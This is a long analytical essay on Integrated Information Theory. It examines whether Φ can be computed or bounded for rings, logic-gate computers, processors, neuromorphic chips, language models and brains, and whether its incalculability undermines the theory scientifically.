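Each of Aaronson's n units holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. At every step, the system treats these numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. Every group of outputs then depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs. All divisions have the same ratio, 2 log₂ p, but their values before normalization range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. The definition had no rule for such a tie, so Φ was undefined. The current rule, which takes the largest value, would have given the maximum, n log₂ p.

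Aaronson avoided the problem by using only half of the points and assigning each to two units. Dividing the system so that units with the same rule stay together now gives the lowest ratio, and Φ is (n/2) × log₂ p, half the information the system can hold. He noted the irony of getting a definite, large Φ by making the system less integrated. He argued that with about 10^14 units, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain, even though the system only evaluates polynomials. Error-correcting codes on DVDs rely on the same operation.

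Aaronson also proposed wiring exclusive-or gates as an expander graph, to answer the possible objection that no physical unit receives inputs from all the others. In an expander graph, each unit has only a few connections, but every group of units connects to a larger group, up to the size of the network. He said he felt safe in asserting that this network would also have a large Φ, but he did not prove it, so he worked out the calculation only for the polynomial example.

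Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014) that Tononi noted the outdated definition but did not base his argument on it. Tononi accepted that a large expander of exclusive-or gates would be conscious and added that an ordinary two-dimensional grid of them would be too. Aaronson put the grid's Φ at about √n, since a straight cut through a square grid of n gates crosses about √n connections. A cut through a line of gates crosses only a few connections however long the line is, so he concluded that the line's Φ stays tiny.

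Tononi defended the grid by describing the experience of looking at a blank wall. We are aware of many locations at once, and of which are near each other and which lie to the left or right. He argued that something physical has to specify all these relations, and that a grid does. He also argued that a theory of consciousness should be judged by established facts about the brain, such as the finding that people remain conscious without a cerebellum, rather than by intuitions about grids.

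Aaronson replied that a rope also has locations in a definite order, so the same reasoning should make a line of gates conscious. He also asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own, and argued that if common sense settles that case, it should be allowed to settle the case of the grid too. This seems a fair objection, though it does not show that the grid is unconscious. Neither man disputed that Φ would be large for such a system, but they disagreed about whether this counts against the theory.

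Mayeux's ring complicates the contrast between the line and the grid, because it is one-dimensional like the line but can have an astronomically large Φ. Its φ_s, the modern counterpart of the quantity Aaronson calculated, also stays small as the ring grows. But φ_s only has to exceed that of the ring's parts, and when it does, the arcs give the ring its large Φ. By the 2023 definitions, a single closed loop of exclusive-or gates would therefore be more conscious than any brain with a smaller Φ.

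### What makes a system provable

The general upper bound assumes the worst about each connection, so it holds for every network but is very loose. All the sharper results depend on special features. Mayeux relied on the rule being linear (each output is a sum of inputs in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), so each damaged unit caused the same loss. Because the ring was symmetrical, an argument about one arc applied to every arc of the same length, and because the system was reversible, he did not have to analyze causes separately. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's shortcut required interchangeable units. Tanabe's ring is both symmetrical and, apart from its noise, linear.

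Ordinary logic gates lack this convenience. An exclusive-or gate loses 1 ibit if it loses any input, whatever state the inputs are in. For a NAND gate, which is OFF only after both inputs were ON, the loss depends on the state:

| Current inputs | Lose the first | Lose the second | Lose both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON, ON | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OFF, ON | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| OFF, OFF | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

These are the base-2 logarithms of the factor by which the probability of the gate's actual next state falls. When one input is OFF and the other is ON, losing both does less damage than losing only the OFF input, because the random inputs partly compensate for each other. Counting the damaged gates is not enough to analyse a circuit with a million of them, because the losses change whenever the circuit's state changes, and in an irregular layout an argument about one group of gates does not apply to the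 next.

Aaronson conjectured that even approximating the older Φ is NP-hard for networks whose units have only a few inputs each. If the same is true of φ_s, then unless P = NP no fast method will compute or even approximate it for every circuit, although proofs for particular families of circuits would still be possible. Repeated structures inside a chip, such as rows of identical memory cells, might supply some of the symmetry, but the control logic around them mostly would not.

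Irregularity is much less of an obstacle to proving that φ_s is low. The limit of 1 ibit per severed connection holds for any gate in any state, so finding a partition that severs few connections is enough.

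## Verdicts on computer hardware

IIT's proponents have argued for more than a decade that digital computers have almost no experience, whatever program they run. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that a computer would experience "next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain. An early critique, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mainly targeted this claim because it would apply to human-level AI on conventional hardware, however the AI was organised or behaved.

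The claim comes in several strengths. Albantakis and colleagues combine two when they write that a computer would emulate us without experiencing anything, or at least anything resembling what we experience. A single partition can show that a computer is not one conscious whole. Showing that it experiences very little requires an upper limit on the Φ of every complex inside it, and showing that it experiences nothing requires establishing that it contains no complexes at all. But if the units are logic gates, any computer with a working memory contains at least one complex under the 2023 formula.

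### A computer of 117 gates

The main evidence is a study that Findlay and colleagues released in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. They designed, on paper, a computer that simulates a small target system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The target has 16 states, so a 64-bit table can list what each gate does after each state.

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer. It has 117 units and resembles a von Neumann machine, the standard design in which a processor works through instructions held in memory. Data registers hold the simulated state, with one unit each for P, Q, R and S. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a switch that uses some signals to select among others, looks up the next state in that table. Buffer units hold the result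 until a clock, slowed by frequency dividers, lets the data registers load it.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the target. Its data registers keep their values in the meantime and then change together, so they go through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

PQRS is a single complex with many distinctions and relations and a high Φ for its size. The computer simulating it has a φ_s of zero as a whole and breaks up into 24 complexes, none of which has a Φ above 6 ibits. Marshall and colleagues report that this holds across the computer's states. They also describe a second target, WXYZ, which follows the cellular automaton Rule 110. Its cause–effect structure is very different from that of PQRS, but the computer's own structures are just as simple when it simulates WXYZ.

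*Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will that discusses the same computer, lists the memory registers and the clock among the parts with a positive φ_s. This makes sense because a memory cell needs feedback to hold its value, and a clock needs it to keep switching back and forth.

Two textbook circuits show the size of Φ to expect from such parts, though the study's own circuits may differ. A memory cell can be built from two inverters that feed each other, where an inverter is a gate that outputs the opposite of its input. Under the 2023 definitions, each inverter forms a distinction with a φ_d of 1. Each also specifies the same state of the other inverter as both its cause and its effect, which adds a self-relation worth 1. The pair together adds nothing, so Φ is 4. A simple clock can be built from three inverters in a ring, which never reaches a stable state. Each inverter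 has a φ_d of 1, and in each of the six states the ring cycles through, only one pair of distinctions is related, with a φ_r of 0.5, so Φ is 3.5.

### Which steps were calculations

A network of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10^35 subsets. Testing one partition of each, at a million per second, would take 5 × 10^21 years, so an exhaustive search cannot have produced the list of 24 complexes. Marshall and colleagues explain that they could use shortcuts because the computer has bottlenecks, the few components through which most influences have to pass.

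| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The computer behaves like PQRS | Calculation, for 16 simulated states |
| PQRS is one complex with a high Φ | Exact calculation on four units |
| The whole computer has a φ_s of zero | Proof: one partition makes no difference |
| The 24 complexes are the only ones among the gates | Proof from bottlenecks, if the shortcuts are sound |
| None of the 24 has a Φ above 6 | Calculation on small sets of units |
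| The result holds in other states | Partly argument, since there are 1.7 × 10^35 states |
| No coarser grain changes the result | Argument from the rules for larger units |
| Bigger versions would give the same result | Argument from the repeated design |
| Gates are the smallest units and never err | Assumption |
| Commercial processors are similar enough | Assumption |

Tiny Blue Dot's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, a funder's description of the project, presents the conclusion as applying at every grain, however one groups the computer's gates in space and time, but 117 gates have too many possible groupings for anyone to have tried them all.

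However, the wiring can determine φ_s at some grains all at once. Suppose one part of a circuit influences another, but the second does not influence the first. A group of gates counts as a larger unit only if its φ_s is positive, which requires that every gate in it can reach every other. No such group can therefore include gates from both parts. Influence between the parts still runs one way regardless of how the gates on each side are grouped or how many updates count as one step, so φ_s for the two parts together stays at zero. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) reached a similar conclusion for an earlier version of the theory, that grouping cannot make a non-integrated system integrated.

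This reasoning does not cover cases where φ_s is zero only because of the current state. While a register is holding its value, it is unaffected by its data input, so cutting that input does not change the next update. Over eight updates, though, the clock opens the register and the input affects its value. Connections that seem idle at the level of single gates can therefore have an effect over a longer time step.

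### The grain at which the computer matches its target

IIT requires a search through all subsystems and all levels of description for the highest value of integrated information. The philosopher David Chalmers asked why that search should never find a substantial value in a von Neumann machine, a question that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses.

If eight updates of the 117-unit computer are counted as one step and its four data registers are treated as four units, their transitions are exactly those of PQRS. If that transition table were valid under IIT, the registers would have the same φ_s, distinctions and Φ as PQRS.

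The rules for larger units prevent this. The four data registers influence one another only through the multiplexer and stored table they share. But under the rules in *Intrinsic units*, a background component can carry the influence of at most one larger unit, and the 2016 paper forbids two larger units from sharing a component. Assigning the multiplexer to P therefore cuts Q, R and S off from one another. Each register, together with any machinery assigned to it, must also be more integrated than any of its parts. Marshall and colleagues similarly argue that coarser grains fail because the computer's intrinsic units do not correspond to the functions it performs and because its bottlenecks prevent a complex with high Φ.

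So the low verdict depends heavily on a rule against units sharing components. Proponents derive the rule from exclusion, the principle that an experience has definite borders, and it does prevent the same hardware from being counted several times. But a computer with four multiplexers, each with its own copy of the part of the table it needs, would behave just like the original and avoid the objection about shared components. Whether its units would pass the remaining tests has to be calculated. The crucial feature of the 117-unit machine seems to be that its simulated units take turns on the same hardware, which is not necessary in a digital machine.

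The search does find 24 small complexes, which is part of the answer to Chalmers. *AI and Consciousness*, a book on the main theories, accordingly treats IIT as potentially very liberal. It interprets IIT as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could easily design ones with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. IIT's proponents could accept the first claim if it refers to memory cells and clocks. They would deny that the AI system itself is conscious, because the program, the chatbot and the machine as a whole are not complexes.

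### From one computer to every computer

Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer can grow to any size and simulate any target while its structure stays simple. *Only what exists can cause* likewise concludes that size and complexity make no difference, although it excludes neuromorphic and quantum computers.

The argument is plausible for this family of computers. A larger version has more registers and a longer table, but the new parts resemble the old ones, so a proof that works for one size might well work for all. But if each member stored its target's table in the same way, the family would soon become impractical, because the table grows exponentially with the number of units. A commercial processor has no such table. It calculates, jumps to different instructions depending on the results, and rewrites its own memory.

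A result for one general-purpose computer does not necessarily hold for others, even though they can all run the same programs. The study's central finding is that two systems can do the same things and have completely different cause–effect structures. Two universal computers can therefore differ in structure, and their universality is no reason to expect them to have the same Φ.

Proponents' confidence has varied. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a computer "would likely" break down into many parts without meaningful causal structure, and Tiny Blue Dot presents the verdict on conventional architectures as an expected result of the project. By 2025, Marshall and colleagues were writing without qualification that standard digital architectures do not support a complex with a high Φ. The 117-unit study supports their view for one design, but extending it to all standard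 architectures still requires a separate argument.

### What a proof for a real processor would need

A large processor has tens of billions of transistors. To show that it contains no complex with a high Φ, one would need:

- a transition table, or rules that generate it, for the physical components;
- the grain with the highest φ_s, or a proof that covers every grain;
- an analysis of the feedback loops that run through clocks, registers, caches and control circuits;
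- a limit on the size of every complex;
- a limit on the Φ of complexes of that size.

Marshall and colleagues do not regard the first item as a major obstacle for artificial systems, since the table follows from the architecture and its update rules. That is right if gates are the units. But the architecture describes how the chip is designed to work. In practice, neighbouring wires disturb each other slightly, and transistors share a power supply and warm each other up. At the physical level, nearly everything on a chip can influence nearly everything else a little, so a wiring test that relies on missing connections would no longer give an exact zero.

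The feedback loops are also more extensive than in the small computer. Results go from the registers to the arithmetic circuits and back, and they determine which instruction comes next. Processor cores exchange data through shared caches, and in many chips the clock speed responds to the workload. One could probably follow the wires from most parts of a processor to most others and back, so the test for strong connectivity would leave one enormous piece.

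Other shortcuts still work on much of the chip, at least if gates are the units and one update is the time step. When the processor is not reading a memory cell, the cell's value makes no difference to the next state of anything outside it, so cutting its outputs has no effect. Any candidate system that combines the cell with outside components therefore has a φ_s of zero. A 32-megabyte cache has about 268 million memory cells, or 1.6 billion transistors at six per cell, and the same argument applies to nearly all of them because they are idle at any given moment.

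Google's tensor processing units, AI chips that speed up the multiplications in neural networks, contain large grids of identical cells. Tononi told Aaronson that a grid of simple gates would be conscious, but that verdict may not apply to these grids, because in the basic design numbers move only to the right and downwards. No cell can influence the cells that send it data, so no set of several cells can be integrated unless some other circuit carries signals back. Each cell's own storage could still form a small complex.

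It is harder to reach a verdict on the working logic of a processor. Cutting a candidate into two equal halves shows that its φ_s is below four times the number of connections severed in one direction. Under Rent's rule, an empirical engineering guideline, the number of wires leaving a block of g gates grows roughly as g^p, with p often between 0.5 and 0.8. If p is 0.6 and a single gate has four wires, a block of half a million gates has about 10,500 external wires. If half of these lead to an equally large neighbouring block, φ_s for the two blocks together is below about 21,000 ibits. This bound hardly helps, because a memory cell made of two inverters has a φ_s of only 2. To show that the cell has a higher φ_s than every large candidate that overlaps it, one would have to find a partition with a far smaller loss for each of those candidates.

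Even when a circuit's halves are connected by only one wire in each direction, this method only gives a limit of 4 ibits, still twice the φ_s of the memory cell. Bottlenecks make the analysis much easier, but a proof also has to use what the gates on either side do.

### Small complexes with a large Φ

Even a proof that a processor breaks up into complexes of six units or fewer would not show that each complex has a low Φ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's general upper bound guarantees a Φ of 6 or less only for single units, and for five or six units the bound exceeds 10^10 ibits.

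Few networks come close to the ceiling, but some small ones still have a substantial Φ. The six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues analysed has a Φ of 11,452, about 1,900 times the limit reported for the complexes in the 117-unit computer. So the low values in the computer come from the simplicity of the parts as well as their size.

For a real chip, this last step may be one of the easier ones. Designers reuse a few types of memory cell, and PyPhi can unfold a structure of six units exactly. The calculation would have to cover each type of small complex in each kind of state, and this would be enough only if someone had first established that the chip contains no other complexes.

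### The argument from few inputs

Before the 117-unit study, proponents had a more general reason to expect a low Φ. Tononi and Koch suspected that a computer, with transistors as its units, would split into many small complexes because each transistor has few inputs and outputs. A cortical neuron, by contrast, has thousands of connections.

Limiting the number of inputs per unit restricts φ_s only loosely. If every unit has at most k inputs, a cut from one half of an n-unit network to the other severs at most kn/2 connections, so φ_s is below 2kn. For a thousand units with three inputs each, this limit allows any value below 6,000 ibits. The arrangement of the connections matters much more than their number per unit.

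Mayeux's exclusive-or ring shows that a system can have a high Φ even when each unit has few inputs. Each unit takes input from only three units and sends output to only three, counting itself both times. Under the 2023 definitions, the whole ring is a complex, and with 20 units its Φ is at least 2.7 × 10^7 ibits.

Engineers could presumably put such a ring on a chip, though nobody seems to have analysed a physical version. Each unit would need an exclusive-or circuit and a storage element that saves the result at every clock tick. At a few dozen transistors per unit, a ring of 20 units would take up a negligible part of a modern processor.

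The theorem would not settle whether that circuit has a large Φ, because it treats each of the 20 units as indivisible. In the chip, each unit is a group of transistors that would first have to qualify as a larger unit. The storage element probably contains a pair of inverters that feed each other, and these are tightly integrated. If the pair has a higher φ_s than the group around it, the group is not a unit, and the theorem's 20-unit system does not exist in the hardware. Even if all 20 groups qualify, some other grain could have a higher φ_s than the ring. The time step raises the same problem, since transistors change state many times between clock ticks.

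Critics cannot use the ring to prove that ordinary chips could be highly conscious under IIT, but proponents also cannot dismiss the possibility just because each gate has few inputs. If gates are units, the theorem directly implies that one could easily design a highly conscious machine, but confirming even this claim requires a calculation at the level of transistors.

### What the revised formula does to the comparison

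The 117-unit study predates the current definition of φ_s, which gives every fully deterministic system a value of zero, according to Mayner and colleagues. Both PQRS and the computer consist of deterministic gates, so at the level of gates, φ_s should be zero for both systems and all of their parts. The computer would still not be a conscious whole, but neither would PQRS, the system it simulates, so the contrast between them would disappear.

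Marshall and colleagues cite the revision and plan to add randomness to both the simulated system and the computer. If every gate erred 1% of the time, φ_s for PQRS could be at most 0.058 ibits, and the computer would be a very poor simulator. A single simulated step involves 117 gates and eight updates, so the chance of no errors would be below one in 10,000, though not every error would matter. They therefore propose to tune the randomness so that the two systems match at a coarser grain.

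The revision also changes which candidates are likely to have the highest φ_s. For gates that rarely err, the new cap on φ_s is roughly proportional to the number of gates. If each gate errs independently once in 10^15 steps, the cap is about 3 × 10^−15 ibits for a two-inverter memory cell and 1.4 × 10^−6 ibits for a billion gates. If the weakest partition of those billion gates lost only 10^−14 ibits, perhaps because of slight electrical interference, the billion gates would have a higher φ_s than the memory cell. Under the 2023 formula, the cell would have had a φ_s of 2 ibits, far higher than that of the billion gates.

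This means that we cannot simply carry over the old picture, in which small, tightly coupled parts have more integrated information than the larger systems around them. It does not show that a processor is one large complex, because many large candidates can be partitioned with no loss of integrated information, and the grain at which integrated information is highest may be coarser than single gates. Larger units can have more real alternatives than the small units inside them, and Mayner and colleagues name outside conditions that fluctuate during a long time step as another source of alternatives. No published analysis seems to have repeated the 117-unit study with the revised formula.

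### Neuromorphic chips

Under IIT, consciousness does not require living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Neuromorphic chips, whose designers imitate the organisation of nervous systems, are the most obvious candidates.

Marshall and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be better suited to integration, because many components work in parallel and signals do not all have to pass through a few central ones. For the same reason, the shortcuts that made the 117-unit computer manageable would not work. As of 2025, they had not yet analysed a neuromorphic design. They plan to have one reproduce the behaviour of a small target, look for complexes, and compare the structures. They leave open whether they will find hardly any structure, a rich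 structure unrelated to the target's, or one that resembles it.

Chips labelled "neuromorphic" differ in whether their neurons share hardware, so little follows from the label alone. In IBM's TrueNorth chip, each core uses one circuit to update 256 simulated neurons in turn. The SpiNNaker machine in Manchester runs its neurons as software on ordinary processor cores. In both, the simulated neurons share hardware, much as P, Q, R and S share a multiplexer. BrainScaleS, which Marshall and colleagues mention as a possible platform, has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron. It is therefore a much better test of what happens when neurons don't have to take turns. However, its second-generation chip has 512 of these circuits, which gives about 10^154 candidate systems even if each circuit counts as a single unit.

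For systems this large, the researchers propose testing samples of partitions and attaching confidence intervals to the resulting φ_s, after calibrating the method on networks small enough for exact calculation. But a minimum is hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose that in a network of 117 units, only a single one-way cut between two groups makes no difference. A million random cuts of that type would include it with a probability of about 6 × 10^−30, so the estimated φ_s would almost certainly be positive even though the true value is zero. Without further knowledge of the network, sampling therefore cannot show that a system is integrated, though it can rule out integration if it happens to include such a cut.

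Comparing the structures also requires a search, because two structures may be identical except for the names of their units. Marshall and colleagues therefore want to try every way of matching the units and keep the best match. Four units can be matched in 24 ways, and 20 units in 2.4 × 10^18 ways.

### Measures computed on language models

Researchers have also applied IIT's formulas, or simpler related ones, to the numbers inside language models. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess AI consciousness, cites one such study. Li (2025) applied measures from IIT 3.0 and 4.0 to sequences of internal representations from transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The representations were of texts from tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe. Li found no statistically significant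 sign of consciousness.

By IIT's own standards, this result is not evidence for or against the machine being conscious, and a high value would not have been either. The theory applies to physical units, whereas an activation in a language model is a number that a program stores, moves and overwrites. The circuit that multiplies it by a weight handles a different activation a moment later. Running the same model on another type of processor, or working through it with pencil and paper, would produce the same activations and the same score. The actual φ_s and Φ could differ each time, because they depend on the physical system doing the calculation.

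The same mistake can lead to a negative verdict if IIT is applied to a transformer's layers instead of the chip that runs them. Information passes through the layers in one direction, and a one-way network has a φ_s of zero. But the layers are part of the program, so this result doesn't show that IIT rules out conscious language models. The chip is full of loops, and a chip built with a separate circuit for each artificial neuron would have a different structure again.

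Chandaria and colleagues accommodate this by treating a system's computations and its intrinsic causal structure as separate levels of description, with IIT at the causal level. Their illustrative credences that current language models are capable of consciousness run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they weight the levels and read the evidence. They stress that this range reflects the assumptions they put in. Measures like Li's belong to the computational level and may be useful for studying how a model processes information. For someone who accepts IIT, the relevant evidence would have to come from the chips in the data centre, but no one has worked out the complexes of a computer with more than 117 gates.

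## Whether incalculability counts against the theory

If nobody can calculate Φ for a brain or a commercial chip, nobody can check the result, and some critics conclude that IIT is not science. In 2023 a group of researchers called it pseudoscience in an open letter quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*. They wanted the label to apply until experimenters could test the whole theory, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that it shares with other theories.

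Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that the obvious test of IIT would be to measure Φ in people. This would require working out how every component of the brain constrains its past and future, at every scale from quantum events to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. They call this "impossible in principle" and add that the theory's proponents readily admit it.

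Albantakis and colleagues, who defend the theory, concede only that exhaustively applying their postulates to realistic systems is "not possible in practice". Nobody could carry out all the manipulations needed for a full TPM, or all the calculations on it, and both would have to be repeated at many grains. Klincewicz and colleagues grant that a theory can be scientific even if current methods cannot test its predictions, so their charge depends on the claim that the obstacle exists "in principle".

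For a finite network with a known TPM, those words are wrong, because a program that tries every case eventually stops. For a brain, they are defensible if they refer to exhaustive search. A set of 300 binary neurons has more joint states than the observable universe has atoms, so no physical computer could go through them all. But this does not rule out a proof or a shortcut, such as the formula that gives φ_s for a copying ring of any size.

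Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), who propose a rival account of consciousness in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, have a different reason for treating the problem as one of principle. Following Barrett and Mediano, they describe IIT's calculations as "not just intractable" but ill-defined, because the calculations require complete knowledge of the states that could precede or follow the present one. They also think any measure of experience should be computationally tractable. Their own measures describe the shape of the path that brain activity traces through its possible states, and they would use the values only for comparisons with a baseline.

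Tractability is a sensible requirement for a measuring instrument, but it is harder to justify for a theory of what consciousness is, because the true theory may be hard to calculate. A theory whose central quantity is intractable still needs other consequences that people can work out and check.

### Predictions that need no value of Φ

Albantakis and colleagues say that IIT has such consequences and call it "eminently testable". Φ should be higher in waking and dreaming than in dreamless sleep or anaesthesia. The main complex should lie where clinical evidence places the substrate of consciousness. Completely disabling part of it should leave a person unaware that anything is missing, and changing the strength of its connections should change experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, their 2025 reply to the charge that IIT is pseudoscience,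 Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues also maintain that the theory explains consciousness in "objective, testable terms".

Experimenters have tested some of these ideas. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* mentions a 2022 review that found 101 empirical studies involving IIT. It also quotes the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik, who co-led a direct test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory and said that her team had falsified one of IIT's predictions. That counts against the view that the theory makes no testable predictions. However, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues point out that these experiments concerned where in the brain the substrate of consciousness lies and which patterns of connectivity go with experience. The experimenters did not compute any measure of integrated information, even a proxy.

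Incalculability counts most against the theory when researchers try to test it, because their experiments don't test the formula directly. The prediction that the back of the cortex supports consciousness depends on assuming that the formula gives higher values to a certain kind of wiring, and that this region has more of it than the rest of the brain, at the right grain. Nobody has calculated φ_s for any of the regions involved. Proponents can therefore respond to a failed prediction by giving up the assumption about the region and keeping the formula, and a successful prediction is only weak evidence for the formula.

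The 2025 revision changed φ_s drastically for some networks, yet the findings from sleep and anaesthesia fit the old and new formulas equally well, because nobody had calculated a brain's φ_s under either.

One prediction is more closely tied to the definitions. IIT distinguishes an inactive neuron, which is silent but could fire, from an inactivated one, which cannot fire. An inactivated unit has no alternative state, so it cannot belong to a complex, whatever the size of the network. If an experimenter disabled neurons in the main complex that were already silent, the brain's activity would stay the same, but according to IIT the experience should change. A theory that ties experience to activity alone would predict no change.

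The INTREPID consortium is trying to test this. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues note that real neurons always have some baseline activity, so the experiment can only approximate the ideal case. A clear positive result would be impressive evidence for one of IIT's strangest claims, and would not require calculating Φ. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the disabled neurons might lie outside the main complex, or the brain's units might be groups of neurons that did not change state. Ruling out either possibility could require the infeasible calculation.

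The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the proponents' main practical success, and *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026) describes it as moving towards clinical use. Klincewicz and colleagues accept that the PCI research is scientific but deny that it tests IIT, because almost any sensible measure of complexity would be higher in waking than in deep sleep. They ask for a measurement that follows directly from the theory's mathematics, as the velocity of a pendulum follows from the equation for its motion.

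### The comparison with physics

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi consider it normal to have to approximate. They compare IIT to statistical physics and quantum mechanics, where exact solutions are also often infeasible. They plan to prove bounds and then tighten them using what is known about a system's connections and symmetries, until they have "well-grounded estimates" for different regions of the brain.

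Quantum mechanics is one precedent, because nobody has an exact closed-form solution of its equations for a helium atom, which has only two electrons. A simple textbook approximation puts the electrons' total energy at −77.5 electronvolts, compared with a measured value of −79.0. A theorem guarantees that this kind of approximation never gives an energy below that of the true solution, so physicists know the direction of the error and can reduce it with a better trial solution.

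The Ising model from statistical physics is an even closer example to IIT. It is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, so n magnets have 2^n joint states, as n binary units do. Physicists sample the states of a large grid to estimate averages, and they calculate the statistical errors of those estimates. They can check the method on the flat square grid, which Lars Onsager solved exactly in 1944.

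IIT has a few solved cases. Tanabe's formula covers copying rings of every size, and Mayeux proved lower bounds on Φ for a family of exclusive-or rings. Researchers could test approximation methods on these rings, although they are much more regular than a brain or a processor. Sampling methods used for the Ising model transfer badly to IIT, because averages in the Ising model depend mostly on typical states, whereas φ_s depends on a single extreme partition.

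Physicists also face minima they cannot find, as in spin glasses, magnetic materials with conflicting interactions, where finding the arrangement with the lowest energy can be NP-hard. They still test theories of these materials by applying a magnetic field and measuring the response. This may be the best precedent for IIT, since the theories have measurable consequences even when physicists cannot find the minimum. But those consequences are numbers, which experimenters can compare with their measurements.

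Researchers can now give error guarantees for φ_s in very small networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* includes a four-unit network in which several partitions tie, which put ordinary estimates of φ_s off by 0.80 ibits. Even so, 65,536 recorded transitions were always enough to establish that φ_s exceeded 0.31. This guarantee holds because it sets only a lower limit, which is valid on both sides of the jump in φ_s at the tie.

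The same paper also shows how much access such guarantees require. If one of four units goes unrecorded, networks can produce identical data even though their φ_s differs by up to 1.13 ibits, almost the whole possible range. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A recording of a human brain leaves out nearly all of its neurons. Even when every unit is recorded, an accurate model of the network does not guarantee an accurate φ_s. Some models fitted to as many as 262,144 transitions predicted the networks' behaviour almost perfectly, but 1% of these models still gave a φ_s wrong by more than 20%.

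The comparison with physics is weakest on measurement, because spectroscopists can measure the energy of helium but no instrument measures consciousness in ibits. People can report whether they were experiencing anything and how similar two experiences were. These reports can confirm that waking ranks above deep sleep, but not a particular value of Φ. If one calculation gave a waking brain a Φ of 10^40 and another gave 10^60, we know of no observation that would show which was right.

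Proponents have a good reply to part of this objection. A crude estimate of Φ might be enough to distinguish a large complex in the cortex from the small complexes in a cerebellum or a computer, because Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect the differences to be "hyper-astronomical". But the differences are that large only if the cortical units form one large complex, which they call a conjecture. Whether the units do so depends on φ_s, whose values can be close together. Albantakis and colleagues describe one six-unit network as only slightly less irreducible than the four-unit complex inside it. A small error in φ_s could therefore put the border of a complex in the wrong place, which could cause a hyper-astronomical error in Φ.

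### Three different complaints

"Nobody can compute Φ" often stands in for complaints that have little to do with computing. They come apart when one asks the same questions about different systems:

| Question | Three-gate circuit | Copying ring of a million units | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone compute Φ? | Yes | Yes, with a formula | No |
| Is Φ uniquely defined? | Yes, once the units are fixed | Yes, once the units are fixed | Disputed |
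| Can anyone check the predicted experience? | No | No | Partly, through reports |

A better algorithm or a new proof could change the first row but not the second, because a system with memory may not have one correct TPM. Only a change to the theory or a discovery about physics could remove that difficulty.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) shows that the last row is independent of the other two. Hanson and Walker designed two controllers for the coin-counting tollbooth that go through the same internal states under different binary codes. They assigned the first code at random, and the resulting wiring has feedback and a Φ above zero. They chose the second code so that signals run in only one direction, which makes Φ zero. Anyone could build both circuits on a table and calculate Φ for each.

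Scientists have to infer another system's experience, so a test of IIT compares the theory's prediction with an inference. If they infer experience from behaviour, they must reach the same verdict about both controllers, and IIT is wrong about at least one of them. If they infer it from the binary codes and the dependencies between the bits, they are using the same facts from which IIT calculates Φ. The prediction and the inference then cannot disagree, so the theory is unfalsifiable. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig et al., 2019) had already concluded that theories of this type are "either false or outside the realm of science".

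The dilemma holds only if one way of inferring experience has to work for everything. Because people have similar brains, proponents can reasonably trust what people say about their experiences without inferring anything from a tollbooth's behaviour. Hanson and Walker consider it inconsistent to rely on behaviour in the laboratory and then reject it when discussing unconscious systems that behave like us. This is inconsistent only if behaviour is taken to be equally good evidence in both cases.

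Differences in Φ itself can also sometimes be detected. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a recurrent network with a φ_s of 0.28 and a one-way chain with a φ_s of zero that respond identically to every input after two updates, so tests on those responses cannot tell them apart. But recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. The recording would show which system is integrated, but not whether integration has anything to do with experience. On that question, both sides accept reports only from human beings.

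### Having a structure and knowing it

A common reply to the objection is that a system has its cause–effect structure whether or not anyone computes it. Albantakis and colleagues describe a complex as existing "for itself, absolutely", and not relative to an observer. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are often critical of the theory, make the related point that the algorithm is a tool for researchers and that IIT does not imply that consciousness is itself a computation.

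A brain does not have to search through its partitions to have an experience. The conditional probabilities in a network determine its minimum partition, even though nobody ever makes the cut. Similarly, a bridge has a breaking load before any engineer works it out, and it does not need to try out every way of collapsing. This is a good answer to one worry about the theory, that it seems absurd for a brain to search through more partitions than there are atoms in the universe, several times a second.

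The reply assumes that Φ is well defined. If physics does not determine a single correct TPM for the brain, there is no fact about what the brain's Φ is. So for the reply to answer the objection that Φ cannot be computed, proponents must also answer the objection that it is not well defined.

The claim that every brain has a definite Φ gives no reason to believe that Φ is the right measure of consciousness. Engineers can trust a calculated breaking load because they have checked such calculations by loading other structures until they broke, but nobody has compared a calculated Φ with an independently measured amount of consciousness.

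Proponents might say that each of us already has access to one such structure by having an experience. But people cannot tell from having an experience what its value of Φ is or whether it is identical to a cause–effect structure, and those who reject IIT have experiences too. In any case, nobody has this kind of access to a chip's structure.

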